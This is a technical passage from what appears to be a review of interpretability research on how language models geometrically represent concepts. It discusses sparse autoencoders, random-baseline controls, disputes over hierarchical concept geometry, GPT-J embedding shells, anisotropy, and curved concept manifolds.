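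The bilinear autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of coordinates rather than the coordinates, so it can't distinguish h from −h. Dooms and colleagues prove that quadratic entries are active far more rarely than linear ones in high dimensions, by a factor of about 10⁵⁶ at d = 1,024. But they apply a threshold of 0.5 to both the cosine and its square, and the square exceeds 0.5 only when the cosine exceeds 0.71 in absolute value. If both entries had the same cut-off for the cosine, the quadratic one would be active twice as often.

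On the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, entries that combined several squares reconstructed activations better than entries with one square, and unrestricted matrices did better still. That order is nearly inevitable, because each kind includes the previous one as a special case. Five dimensions captured most of the combined entries well, which is more informative. Some entries fit familiar concepts, such as years or places in the United States, though Dooms and colleagues picked these examples by hand. When they changed only the sparsity penalty, individual entries agreed by 15 to 50%, but the subspaces that the dictionaries covered agreed by more than 90% at similar penalties. This suggests that subspaces are more stable to study than individual entries, although the comparison did not vary the random start.

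Another approach is to group the directions of an ordinary SAE after training. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) divided the 16,384 directions of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B into 512 or 768 groups, each close to a low-dimensional subspace, and looked for groups whose activations fill a triangle or tetrahedron. In small models trained on artificial sequences, such shapes represent the model's uncertainty about a hidden state, with certainty at the corners and mixtures in between.

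Thirteen groups qualified, and so did three of the random groupings that Levinson made for comparison. He then tested whether a point's position inside the shape predicts the next token better than the best single entry does. Five of the thirteen passed in at least one of two regions and, by the reported figures, none of the three random ones did. That could easily be luck, because if five of all sixteen groups were bound to pass, three picked at random would include none of them about 29% of the time. The test also favours the shapes, since a position in a triangle consists of two numbers and a single entry is only one. One of the five groups seems to distinguish first, second and third person, and had the highest score when Levinson pushed activations towards its corners. Most other groups scored no better than random ones when he did this.

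### The dispute over usefulness

Much of the criticism of SAEs comes from comparisons with simpler methods. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues measured how often a method ranks a text that contains a concept above one that does not. A vector made by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it was right about 94% of the time, compared with about 70% for SAE entries chosen by their published descriptions. Using labelled examples to choose the entries raised the SAE figure to about 92%, so most of the gap came from relying on the descriptions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether SAE readings improve probes on more than a hundred data sets, including cases with few, unbalanced or wrong labels. SAEs performed best on some data sets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent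 gain.

SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly. Zaher and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions raised a model's prediction loss several times more than random changes of the same size did. The part of an activation that an SAE leaves out is therefore small in magnitude but has a large effect on the model's predictions.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* defends sparse autoencoders by attributing much of this record to the habit of interpreting entries one at a time. If an entry covers only one stretch of a curve, its description will be vague, and pushing an activation along it will move the activation off the curve. The paper also lists practical uses, including debugging deployed models and proposing biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, though Goodfire took part in some of that work. The explanation based on curves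 is plausible for years and colours, but it does not explain why a dictionary lacks a good entry for tench, which a flat cut separates well.

The case for SAEs is stronger where no labels exist. Zhang and colleagues searched Gemma-2-2B for pairs of entries in which one was active on at least 70% of the tokens that activated the other. When the broader entry was active on less than 1% of all tokens, 70% of the pairs were a category and a member, such as news media and Reuters. The search needed no list of categories, whereas a probe would have needed labels for each one. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that probes are better for studying concepts researchers can already name, and that SAEs are mainly useful for suggesting new ones.

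## Comparisons with random vectors and shuffled concepts

Plots, probes and sparse autoencoders give results for any data, including data with no concepts in it. To check whether a result reflects something the model learned, a researcher can repeat the measurement on data that lacks the supposed structure, a comparison called a random baseline. It matters most in high dimensions, where random vectors look organised. They are nearly perpendicular to one another, they lie in thin shells, and a hyperplane can separate almost any one from the rest.

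### What a baseline keeps and what it removes

Suppose the vectors of 50 animal words in a space of 2,048 dimensions have an average cosine of 0.1. For random directions, the average over the 1,225 pairs would be 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.0006, so random directions can't explain the result. But if all words in the vocabulary share an offset, any 50 of them might have an average cosine of 0.1. The researcher can check this by repeatedly drawing 50 random words from the same vocabulary, which share the offset but not a common meaning. If the animal words still have a higher average cosine, the reason could be that most of them are rare nouns, and the researcher can test this by drawing only rare nouns.

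Each baseline rules out some explanations but not others. An untrained copy of the model shows what the architecture and the texts produce before any learning. *Flag Varieties* (2026) uses both random vectors and untrained weights to study how much the subspaces of a layer's attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, overlap. For the smallest GPT-2, random subspaces of the same size overlap by 0.083 on the paper's scale, and an untrained GPT-2 had the same score. The trained models scored higher. *Flag Varieties* warns that a network trained on some simpler task might also score higher, so the excess need not come from learning language.

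### The causal inner product

A dispute over how language models represent categories shows how much conclusions can depend on the choice of baseline. It concerns a language model's last step, which compares the final activation λ(x) for a text x with a vector γ(y), called the unembedding, for each token y in the vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). As with embeddings, the angles between unembeddings are partly arbitrary. Applying an invertible matrix to the unembeddings can change the angles without changing the probabilities, if the activations are transformed to compensate. So can adding the same vector to every unembedding, with no change to the activations.

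Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, use meaning to choose among the possible inner products. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as a person's sex and the language of a text can. A causal inner product is one under which the directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal. They estimate it by whitening the unembeddings:

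g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − γ̄),

where γ̄ is the average unembedding and Cov(γ) the covariance matrix. Whitening gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 in every direction. If two concepts vary independently across the vocabulary, it also makes their directions orthogonal.

Park and colleagues then define a vector ℓ_w for each category w, such as "animal". Ideally, every word in the category has the same inner product with ℓ_w, equal to the squared length of ℓ_w, and every other word has an inner product of 0. Moving an activation along ℓ_animal then makes all animal words more probable without favouring mammals over birds. From this they prove that, in a hierarchy of categories, the step from a general concept to a specific one, ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal, is orthogonal to ℓ_animal, and so is the difference between two specific ones, ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal. They represent a set of alternatives, such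 as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, as a polytope, the convex hull of their vectors.

"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" tested its theory on Gemma-2B, a small Google model with 2,048 coordinates and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The categories came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a" relations, and included 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words each. If ℓ_parent is the vector for a category and ℓ_child is the vector for one of its subcategories, the theory predicts that ℓ_child − ℓ_parent is perpendicular to ℓ_parent, and the measured cosines between them were close to 0. In plots, the vectors for animals and plants were at right angles to the differences between kinds of animal, and the kinds of animal were at the corners of a polytope. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

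### Bleggs, rubes and nonsense categories

Golechha and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on categories that should not have this geometry. They used emotions grouped under headings such as joy and sadness, and five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each. According to an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, one nonsense category began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". Both sets produced right angles and polytopes much like those of the animals, and so did animal categories with untrained unembeddings.

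Their explanation starts with a model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can then make all the token vectors orthogonal, and the predicted right angles appear for any hierarchy one cares to invent. Take six tokens a, b, c, d, e and f, represented by orthogonal vectors of length 1. Call the first three "bleggs" and the others "rubes", and divide the bleggs into a "lant" (a), a "nant" (b) and a "blip" (c). The vector for a category is the average of its members, so ℓ_blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and ℓ_lant = a. Then

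ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0,

ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0,

(ℓ_blegg − ℓ_rube) · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_nant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

Golechha and colleagues use the sum a + b + c for the bleggs instead of the average. With the sum, the first product is 1 − 3 = −2, so their version of the example fails there. The average has the length that Park and colleagues' definition requires, and with it the argument works. (Subtracting the mean of six vectors actually leaves cosines of −0.2 between them rather than 0, but all three products are still 0.)

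Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues argue that they are nearly orthogonal, with typical cosines of about 1/√2,048, or 0.022, so invented hierarchies still satisfy the equations approximately. Whitening makes the typical cosine across the whole vocabulary about this small, whether or not the model is trained. But it doesn't determine which pairs of words have the larger cosines, so any learned structure would have to appear in the choice of pairs.

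### Why almost any categories form a polytope

The polytopes are even easier to obtain, because any three points not on a line form a triangle and any four not in a plane form a tetrahedron. Four random vectors in 2,048 dimensions form a nearly regular tetrahedron, since the distances between them are nearly equal. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, training packed concepts into two or three dimensions, and only certain shapes appeared.

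Random points almost never land inside a polytope such as the hull of mammal, bird and fish, where one might hope that a word would be a mixture of the three. The hull of k points lies in a flat subspace of at most k − 1 dimensions. If k is at most 2,048, this subspace has no volume in the full space, so a random point falls into it with probability zero.

Adding more random vectors barely increases the chance that their convex hull contains a new one. A hyperplane can separate each of 256,000 random vectors from all the others, as in Gorban and Tyukin's separation theorem, so each one lies outside the convex hull of the rest. Golechha and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi which implies that the hull would start to contain new points only with roughly 10³⁰⁵ vectors.

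Kiho Park defended the polytopes in a reply on the forum LessWrong, arguing that the contribution was giving concept vectors a length and that polytopes then follow naturally from the definition. Ideally, all the words in a category would project onto its corner, but in Gemma they scatter around it. This is a fair description of the theory, but if polytopes follow from the definition, finding one is no evidence for the theory. Evidence would have to come from words that fall near the corners but were not used to fit the vectors.

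### Joy and sadness

Golechha and colleagues also found that words for joy had inner products near 0 with the sadness vector. They consider this absurd because joy and sadness, as opposites, should point in opposite directions. But Park and colleagues' definition predicts this result, because a word for joy, like a word for furniture, lacks the property of sadness.

Park pointed out that the plot contained no estimate of the joy vector. When he estimated the joy and sadness vectors from the critics' own word lists, their cosine was 0.22, and the cosine between the sadness vector and their difference was 0.68. The two vectors are therefore neither opposite nor orthogonal. A cosine of 0.22 is about ten times the typical value for random directions, and a positive value makes sense if the vectors share a component for "emotion".

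### What the shuffled controls leave standing

Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked sufficient baselines. The published version has several, which address different parts of the critique.

One control replaces each category's parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine between ℓ_child − ℓ_parent and ℓ_parent then moves far from 0, and Park and colleagues conclude that the right angles are not merely a by-product of high dimension. The change is large because the difference contains the negative of the parent vector. If two unrelated vectors v and p are orthogonal and have the same length, v − p has a cosine of −0.71 with p. The near-orthogonality of random vectors, which critics point to, therefore doesn't explain the parent-child result by itself, though it does explain the other right angles, such as the one between ℓ_animal and ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal, which would appear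 for any three unrelated vectors.

A second control shuffles the unembeddings among the tokens, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "France". This keeps the word lists but removes the link between vectors and meanings. The right angles between parent and child concepts remained because the lists were still nested, with every word on the mammal list also on the animal list. The critics were right on this test, since the original measurement gave the same result when the vectors no longer matched the words' meanings.

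Park and colleagues then broke the inclusion by estimating each category from its own random 70% of the words. The right angles survived in the real unembeddings but not in the shuffled ones, where the cosines moved to around −0.2. A short calculation reproduces this value. Suppose the shuffled word vectors are orthogonal and equally long, each category's vector is the average of its sampled words, and the parent has r times as many words as the child. Only 70% of the child's sampled words are then in the parent's sample, and the cosine is

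−0.3 / √(r − 0.4),

which is −0.20 when r is 2.65.

The same calculation shows that the cosine returns to 0 if the animal words left out of the parent's sample have the same inner product with ℓ_animal as the words in it. The surviving right angles therefore depend on the vector working for words it was not fitted to. Park and colleagues had also tested this directly by fitting each vector to 70% of a category's words and measuring its inner products with the rest. The average was close to the predicted value, and close to 0 after shuffling. The right angles and the successful predictions for new words are thus largely the same evidence.

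In Gemma, the vectors for categories that share a parent, such as mammal and bird, have clearly positive cosine similarity, but they are nearly orthogonal after shuffling. Neither set inclusion nor whitening can produce that difference.

Park and colleagues' steering test is weaker than it looks. They added a normalised direction to the final activation and calculated how much this changed the log odds between pairs of words.

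| Direction added | Change between the parent categories | Change between two child categories |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | −0.1 ± 1.2 (mammal, reptile) |
| Fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | 0.4 ± 1.5 (crystal, food) |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | −0.2 ± 1.1 (athlete, player) |

Because the last step is linear, each change equals the inner product of the direction with the difference between two word vectors, regardless of the text. The test therefore measures the same geometry again. A random direction of length 1 would change the log odds between two whitened words by 0 ± 1.4, so it would disturb the child categories about as little as the chosen directions did. Even the large changes need a comparison, because the same calculation gives a change of about 9 for vectors fitted to two random lists of 50 words, when tested on those same words.

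### A hierarchy from word counts

Shuffling can show that the hierarchy in Gemma is not an artifact of the method, but it can't explain why the hierarchy exists. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose that the hierarchy comes from which words appear near each other. In their data, two words occur together more often the closer they are in WordNet, and the excess over chance falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them.

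Nava and Wyart use this curve in the co-occurrence matrix that Karkada and colleagues used to explain the circle of months. In a symmetrical tree, swapping the two branches below any word leaves all distances unchanged. The matrix's eigenvectors can therefore be chosen so that each has either the same values on both branches or values of opposite sign. Nava and Wyart prove that the eigenvectors for broad splits have larger eigenvalues than those for fine splits. For a small tree of organisms, one axis separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

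One test of the theory compared its predicted axes with the main axes of Gemma-2B's unembeddings, using thousands of 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. The axes agreed much more closely than they did for shuffled words, with or without whitening. This makes it less likely that whitening creates the hierarchy.

They also repeated Park and colleagues' parent-child test on vectors computed from the fitted curve alone. The cosines were again close to 0, and shuffling the parents again moved them far from it. So vectors that encode only co-occurrence reproduce the pattern that Park and colleagues derived from the requirements of steering. On this evidence, the hierarchy in Gemma's unembeddings is real, but it doesn't show that the model has a special mechanism for handling hierarchies.

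All of this concerns the final layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method also requires concepts that fit into a single token, which excludes most named people and places.

### Two shells and a torus in GPT-J

The second case is a pattern in the token embeddings of GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, that seemed to result from training. The model has 50,257 tokens, each with an embedding of 4,096 coordinates. In *Mapping the semantic void*, Watkins (2023) found that almost all of these embeddings lie at a distance of about 2 from the origin and about 1 from their average, or centroid, which is itself 1.718 from the origin. He concluded that the tokens occupy the intersection of two spherical shells with different centres, and drew it in three dimensions as a torus, or ring.

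A commenter on the post, leogao, reproduced the two shells with random numbers. He drew 10,000 points from a single Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions and added 3 to every coordinate. The points lay about 100 from the origin, since √(1,000 × 9 + 1,000) = 100, and about 32 from their average.

The same happens around any reference point. Let c be the centroid, s the typical distance of a token from it, and p any fixed point. The squared distance from a token x to p is

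‖x − p‖² = ‖x − c‖² + ‖c − p‖² + 2(x − c)·(c − p).

In a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud, x − c is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so the last term is small and every token is about √(s² + ‖c − p‖²) from p. With s = 1.003 and p at the origin, this gives 1.99, which matches the norms Watkins measured. Two tokens should be about √2 × 1.003 = 1.418 apart, and he found an average of 1.419 over ten million pairs. He accepted that the shells are a general property of such clouds and added a note to the post.

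The torus is also an artefact of drawing in three dimensions. Two spheres in three dimensions meet in a circle, but in 4,096 dimensions they meet in another sphere with one dimension fewer, as a commenter noted. The supposed ring is the region of the cloud perpendicular to the line from the origin to the centroid, where nearly all points of a high-dimensional sphere lie.

The single Gaussian fits the averages but not the extremes. In a Gaussian of this dimension, distances from the centroid should vary by only about 0.01, so all 50,257 tokens should lie between about 0.95 and 1.05. Watkins found around 1,500 outside the range from 0.9 to 1.1, some as close as 0.06. No pair in a comparable Gaussian cloud would be closer than about 1.3, but the closest of his sampled pairs were 0.043 apart, so some tokens must form tight groups.

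### The offset that the baseline does not explain

Dmitry Vaintrob agreed in the comments that random vectors would produce the shells, but noted that the centroid is unexpectedly far from the origin. If 50,257 independent vectors of length 2 pointed in random directions, their average would have a length of about 2/√50,257, or 0.009. The actual centroid is almost 200 times as far from the origin.

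A centroid at 1.718 means that the tokens mostly point the same way. As with Pythia's activations, the average cosine follows from the length of the average vector. The average cosine here is about 1.718²/2², or 0.74, so two randomly chosen tokens are only about 42 degrees apart. Leogao's demonstration added the offset by hand, so it shows the effects of an offset but not its origin.

Nobody in the discussion established what causes the offset. One commenter suggested that the centroid points towards meanings that have many near-synonyms. Another possibility is that the offset persists because it has very little effect. A vector shared by all tokens carries no information about which token is present, and later layers can compensate for it, so training may put little pressure on the model to remove it.

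The tokens nearest the centroid include many "glitch tokens", such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which GPT models often cannot repeat when asked. Watkins reports a common explanation that these strings were so rare in training that their embeddings hardly moved from their random starting points. This is hard to reconcile with their closeness to the centroid, because independent random starting vectors centred on the origin would be nearly perpendicular to the centroid and therefore at least 1.7 away from it. Either the glitch tokens' embeddings moved during training or the starting vectors already shared the centroid's offset from the origin.

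### Definitions of points that are not tokens

Watkins also tested how GPT-J defines points in the space between its token embeddings. He picked a hundred random points at each of 112 distances from the centroid, gave each point to the model as the embedding of an invented word, and asked for a typical definition. At the centroid, the answer was "a person who is not a member of a group", and the answers changed with distance from it.

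| Distance from the centroid | Angle to the centroid | Common definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3° | People who do or don't belong to a group |
| 1 | 30° | Group members, authority, states of being, abilities |
| 10 | 80° | Small, round, flat or pointed things, animals, holes |
| 100 | 89° | Similar things, but less often |
| 1,000 | 89.9° | People in groups with a common characteristic |

The angles follow from the centroid's length, because a random step is nearly perpendicular to the centroid. They matter because of layer normalisation, which shifts a vector and rescales it to a fixed length before each layer processes it. Joseph Miller objected in the comments that one should interpret embeddings only after this operation. A layer's input then depends on an embedding's direction but not its length, so the first layer receives almost the same input for a point at distance 100 as for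 one ten times further out in the same direction.

Distance still matters because each layer in GPT-J adds its output to the running vector, and the rescaling applies only to the copy that the next layer receives. If the embedding is a thousand units long, these additions barely turn it, so later layers receive nearly the same direction as the first. That could explain why the definitions become uniform again at large distances, though nobody in the discussion tested it.

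Watkins replied that layer normalisation was probably not the cause of the vague definitions, because GPT-J also defined an empty pair of quotation marks as "a person who is a member of a group". Someone with access to the base version of GPT-4 told him that it gave the same answer. The empty quotation marks provide the baseline that the experiment needed. The model gives this definition even when there is no word to define, so the phrase looks like a default answer. Getting it for a point near the centroid is therefore no evidence that the point has that meaning.

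Other results fit this reading. When the prompt began "According to the dictionary", about 90% of points at distance 0.1 were defined as "to be" or "to become", and none as groups of people. GPT-3 also gave definitions about group membership for several glitch tokens, words it had presumably learned little about. The mentions of small round objects at middle distances are harder to explain as a default. A useful control would sample points around other centres that are as far from the origin as the centroid is. Watkins sampled around the origin itself and found no such layers, but points near the origin are all about 1.7 from the centroid, so the variety of their definitions is what one would expect from his own table of distances.

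### A checklist of controls

The errors in both cases suggest which controls a claim about the placement of concepts should pass.

| Control | What it keeps | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with the same mean and variances | Offset and dominant axes | The overall shape of the cloud |
| Untrained weights | Texts and architecture | Geometry that exists before learning |
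| Shuffled labels | All latents and the category sizes | A method that fits any categories |
| Random words matched for frequency and length | Surface properties of the words | Similarity due to rarity or spelling |
| Separate training samples for each concept | Categories and latents | Overlap between the word lists |
| Vectors built from word counts | Co-occurrence in the text | A mechanism specific to the concept |
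| An empty or meaningless input | The prompt and the model | A default answer |

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) retrains each probe on random vectors and subtracts the resulting score from the original. The random coordinates lie between 0 and 1, so the vectors share an offset and have an average cosine of 0.75, close to that of GPT-J's tokens. Coordinates centred on zero would have removed this offset as well as the meaning, so the difference in scores could have reflected either.

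*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses different baselines for different measurements. It shuffles the labels when testing whether a linear classifier can separate two sets of conditions. When testing whether a classifier trained under some conditions works under others, it shuffles the coordinates separately within each condition, which destroys their alignment across conditions. This second shuffle moves any dominant coordinate to a different position in each condition, so a single large coordinate might be enough for the unshuffled data to score above the baseline.

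*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) uses random category labels, an untrained model, a shuffled layer order, and a comparison of PCA, UMAP and t-SNE plots as controls. The comparison of plots is the least convincing, because UMAP and t-SNE both exaggerate the gaps between clusters, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared error.

*Context Is King* (2026) gives models a scrambled order of the days or months in the prompt and measures whether the activations rearrange to match it. For the seven days, the study compares the result with all 5,040 possible orderings, and the imposed order ties for the best fit with 14 others. Most of these ties are unavoidable, because rotating or reversing a cycle of seven gives 14 equivalent orderings, including the original. To control for the narrow cone that a shared offset creates, a separate baseline keeps the cone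 but removes the order. For sets of twelve, such as the months, none of 2,000 random draws matched the real score.

The controls in *Learning to Read Out* (2026) come closest to those needed in the dispute over Gemma. The study trains probes for WordNet categories on the unembeddings of Pythia-160M at 32 training checkpoints. One comparison probe uses only surface information about each token, including its frequency, its length in characters, the norm of its vector and whether it begins with a space. If this probe does as well as the real one, the real probe's success may not depend on the category's meaning. A second comparison replaces the category with random tokens that match it in these surface properties, and a third shuffles labels only among tokens that match each other in them.

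The study repeats each random comparison 20 times per category. The real result is counted along with the 20 random ones, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and a category passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only if it beats all 20 random versions. A category with no real signal would still beat them all by chance at one or two of the 32 points on average. With 999 repetitions, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.001.

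## Observed placement of concepts in trained language models

### A narrow range of directions

Almost any two activations of a trained language model point in similar directions. Kawin Ethayarajh reported this in 2019 for three early models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. He measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words in context, and in GPT-2's last layer the average similarity was close to 1. Researchers call this property anisotropy and often describe the activations as lying in a narrow cone.

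Newer models also show anisotropy. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) ran parallel sentences in ten languages through 21 models and averaged the cosines of 5,000 random pairs of activations. They also counted the principal components needed to explain 98% of the variance. To see whether languages share a region, they measured how often a token's five nearest neighbours include tokens from other languages, using an overlap score from 0 (complete separation) to 1.

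| Model | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance | Overlap between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 | 0.25 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 | 0.40 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 | 0.44 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 | 0.15 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 | 0.63 |

At an average cosine of 0.99, two activations are typically 8 degrees apart, whereas random directions would be nearly perpendicular. If the activations have similar lengths, they share an offset about ten times as long as their typical distance from it, so only these small deviations distinguish one text from another.

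OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine similarity between concepts, but after PCA subtracts the mean vector, the remaining variation is spread over 3,477 of 4,096 axes in OPT and lies almost entirely along two axes in Qwen. A high average cosine similarity is therefore not enough to determine whether concepts vary along two dimensions or thousands.

The two dominant axes probably come from massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), these coordinates are largely the same for every input. The extreme values occur at attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of the model's attention regardless of content. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-7B. One or two components held 50 to 90% of the variance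 where the values were large, but it took hundreds of components to hold that much where the values grew gradually.

A few tokens can make one coordinate dominate the variance. If one coordinate is 8,000 for one token in a hundred and 0 for the rest, and the other 1,535 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 10, the first coordinate accounts for about 80% of the total variance. But it barely affects the average cosine, because a random pair almost never contains two tokens with the large value. A cosine of 0.99 between ordinary tokens requires an offset that they all share.

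Different proposed causes may explain different parts of anisotropy. Holmström and colleagues list a common shift of all embeddings, the dynamics of self-attention and the effects of Adam, a widely used training algorithm. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) adds the syntax of language, which may favour a few directions that training then amplifies. A common shift fits OPT well, since centring removes most of the concentration, but it cannot explain Qwen's two axes.

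Comparisons between architectures give some support to the idea that self-attention contributes to anisotropy. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) reports that Pythia models are more anisotropic than state-space models, which process text without self-attention. It also cites earlier work in which Pythia was less anisotropic than other transformers. Schulte and Rügamer's cosines instead show Pythia-6.9B as more anisotropic than Llama-3.1-8B, but they come only from the last token of each prompt, so the choice of tokens and layers may matter as much as the model.

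The directions of greatest variance can also carry very little of the information a researcher wants. Holmström and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, most of the information about a text's language lies outside the two largest components. One published measure of sharing between languages keeps only the components that hold 98% of the variance. By that measure, 90% of Qwen's tokens fit another language better than their own, compared with 3% of XGLM's, even though XGLM's neighbourhoods mix languages about as much as BLOOM-7.1B's. Of four measures, only the neighbour-based score remained linked to performance across languages under all the study's controls.

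A simple correction is to compare each cosine similarity with the average for unrelated texts. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that this average, μ, was above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen models. It subtracts μ from each cosine and divides the result by 1 − μ, so a cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.5 when μ is 0.90.

### Groups of directions that are active together

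The cone describes whole activations, each of which mixes many concepts. To study the concepts separately, *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2024) treats the dictionary directions of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B as points and examines their arrangement at three scales.

Researchers looked for parallelograms at the smallest scale. If the vector from a country to its capital is the same for every country, then Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern form a parallelogram. If the vectors are parallel but differ in length, the four points form a trapezoid. The researchers computed the differences between pairs of dictionary directions and grouped similar ones, but found mostly noise.

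To find out why, they examined the model's activations for word pairs with a known relation. At layer 0, the differences between the paired words' activations varied mainly with word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. They removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds axes along which groups differ from each other much more than members of the same group do. This made the groups much tighter and the parallelograms more regular.

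This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method uses the relation labels to choose its axes. With more dimensions than word pairs, it could tighten the groups even if the labels were arbitrary. A better test would fit the axes on some pairs and check for parallelograms among the rest. The result still shows that a property as trivial as spelling can hide a relation.

At the middle scale they asked whether concepts that are active in the same texts also have similar directions. They used a layer-12 dictionary with about 16,000 entries, of which 41 were active on average, and 50,000 documents divided into blocks of 256 tokens. If Pᵢ is the share of blocks in which entry i is active and Pᵢⱼ the share in which i and j both are, their correlation is

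φᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / √(Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)).

Li and colleagues used only these correlations, not the directions, to divide the entries into groups they call lobes. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

The lobes agreed with groups based only on the cosines between directions, and this agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than after shuffling. In a second test, a classifier predicted an entry's lobe from its direction with accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions.

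These numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the pattern is. With 16,000 entries, even modest agreement is many standard deviations from zero. For two lobes of equal size, groupings that agree on only about 64% of entries, compared with 50% by chance, would give a result 954 standard deviations above chance. The comparison with random directions is still useful, because Shi and colleagues describe a study in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

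Later work makes the lobes plausible, but it did not repeat the measurement. Related words also clustered in the small networks of Prieto and colleagues, where only co-occurrence could have caused it. However, Costa and Tolooshams found that the dictionary's design affects the angles between entries that are active together, so the lobes may reflect that design as well as Gemma's geometry.

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured the variance of each dictionary's whole set of directions along its principal axes. Over the 100 widest axes, the variance fell roughly as a power of the axis's rank, with an exponent of −0.24 at layer 0, −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.25 at layer 24. A cloud equally wide in every direction would have nearly equal variances. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers compress information into fewer components.

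The compression is mild. With an exponent of −0.47, the cloud is about three times as wide along the first axis as along the hundredth. The effective dimension of those 100 axes is about 70 at layer 12 and 93 at layer 0. The spread is far more even than in Qwen's activations, where two axes dominate. Because every dictionary direction has the same length, this measure does not reflect how often or how strongly each concept is active.

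They also estimated how clustered the directions are in each layer by comparing the cloud's entropy with that of a Gaussian cloud with the same variances. By their definition, a larger gap means more clustering. But they describe the middle layers as both especially clustered and having a smaller gap, so it is unclear from this measurement which layers are most clustered.

### Distance along a curve

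Concepts whose values have a natural order often lie on curves. Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week and the months lie on circles. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* includes plots of Llama-3.1-8B's activations in which similar ages lie close together along a curve, as do similar temperatures.

Modell and colleagues proposed in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) that distance along such a curve, rather than straight through the space, matches distance between the concept's values. The argument needs only the cosine rule. Suppose activations have length 1 and the cosine between two of them depends on the distance t between their values, falling as 1 − ct²/2 when t is small. The squared distance between the activations is then

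2 − 2(1 − ct²/2) = ct².

A small step of t in the concept therefore moves the activation by √c × t. These steps add up, so the length of a long path is √c times the total distance between the values. The straight line between the path's ends is shorter because the path curves. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, then along the arc Thursday is three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is, but in a straight line it is only 2.2 times as far.

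Cosines are therefore informative between neighbouring values but much less so between distant ones. The argument also depends on the model having activations all along the path. Years and colours could meet this condition, but Gupta and colleagues found no activations along the arcs between the days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B, so distance along those arcs has little meaning.

### Why a character count bends through six dimensions

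The most detailed example of a curve comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the model predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it must compute how many characters the current line contains. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku usually predicted the line breaks correctly.

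Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages traced a twisted curve, and six principal components held 95% of their variance. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count. This result does not require the count to lie along a straight line, because a linear probe can also read a count from a curve that advances steadily in some direction.

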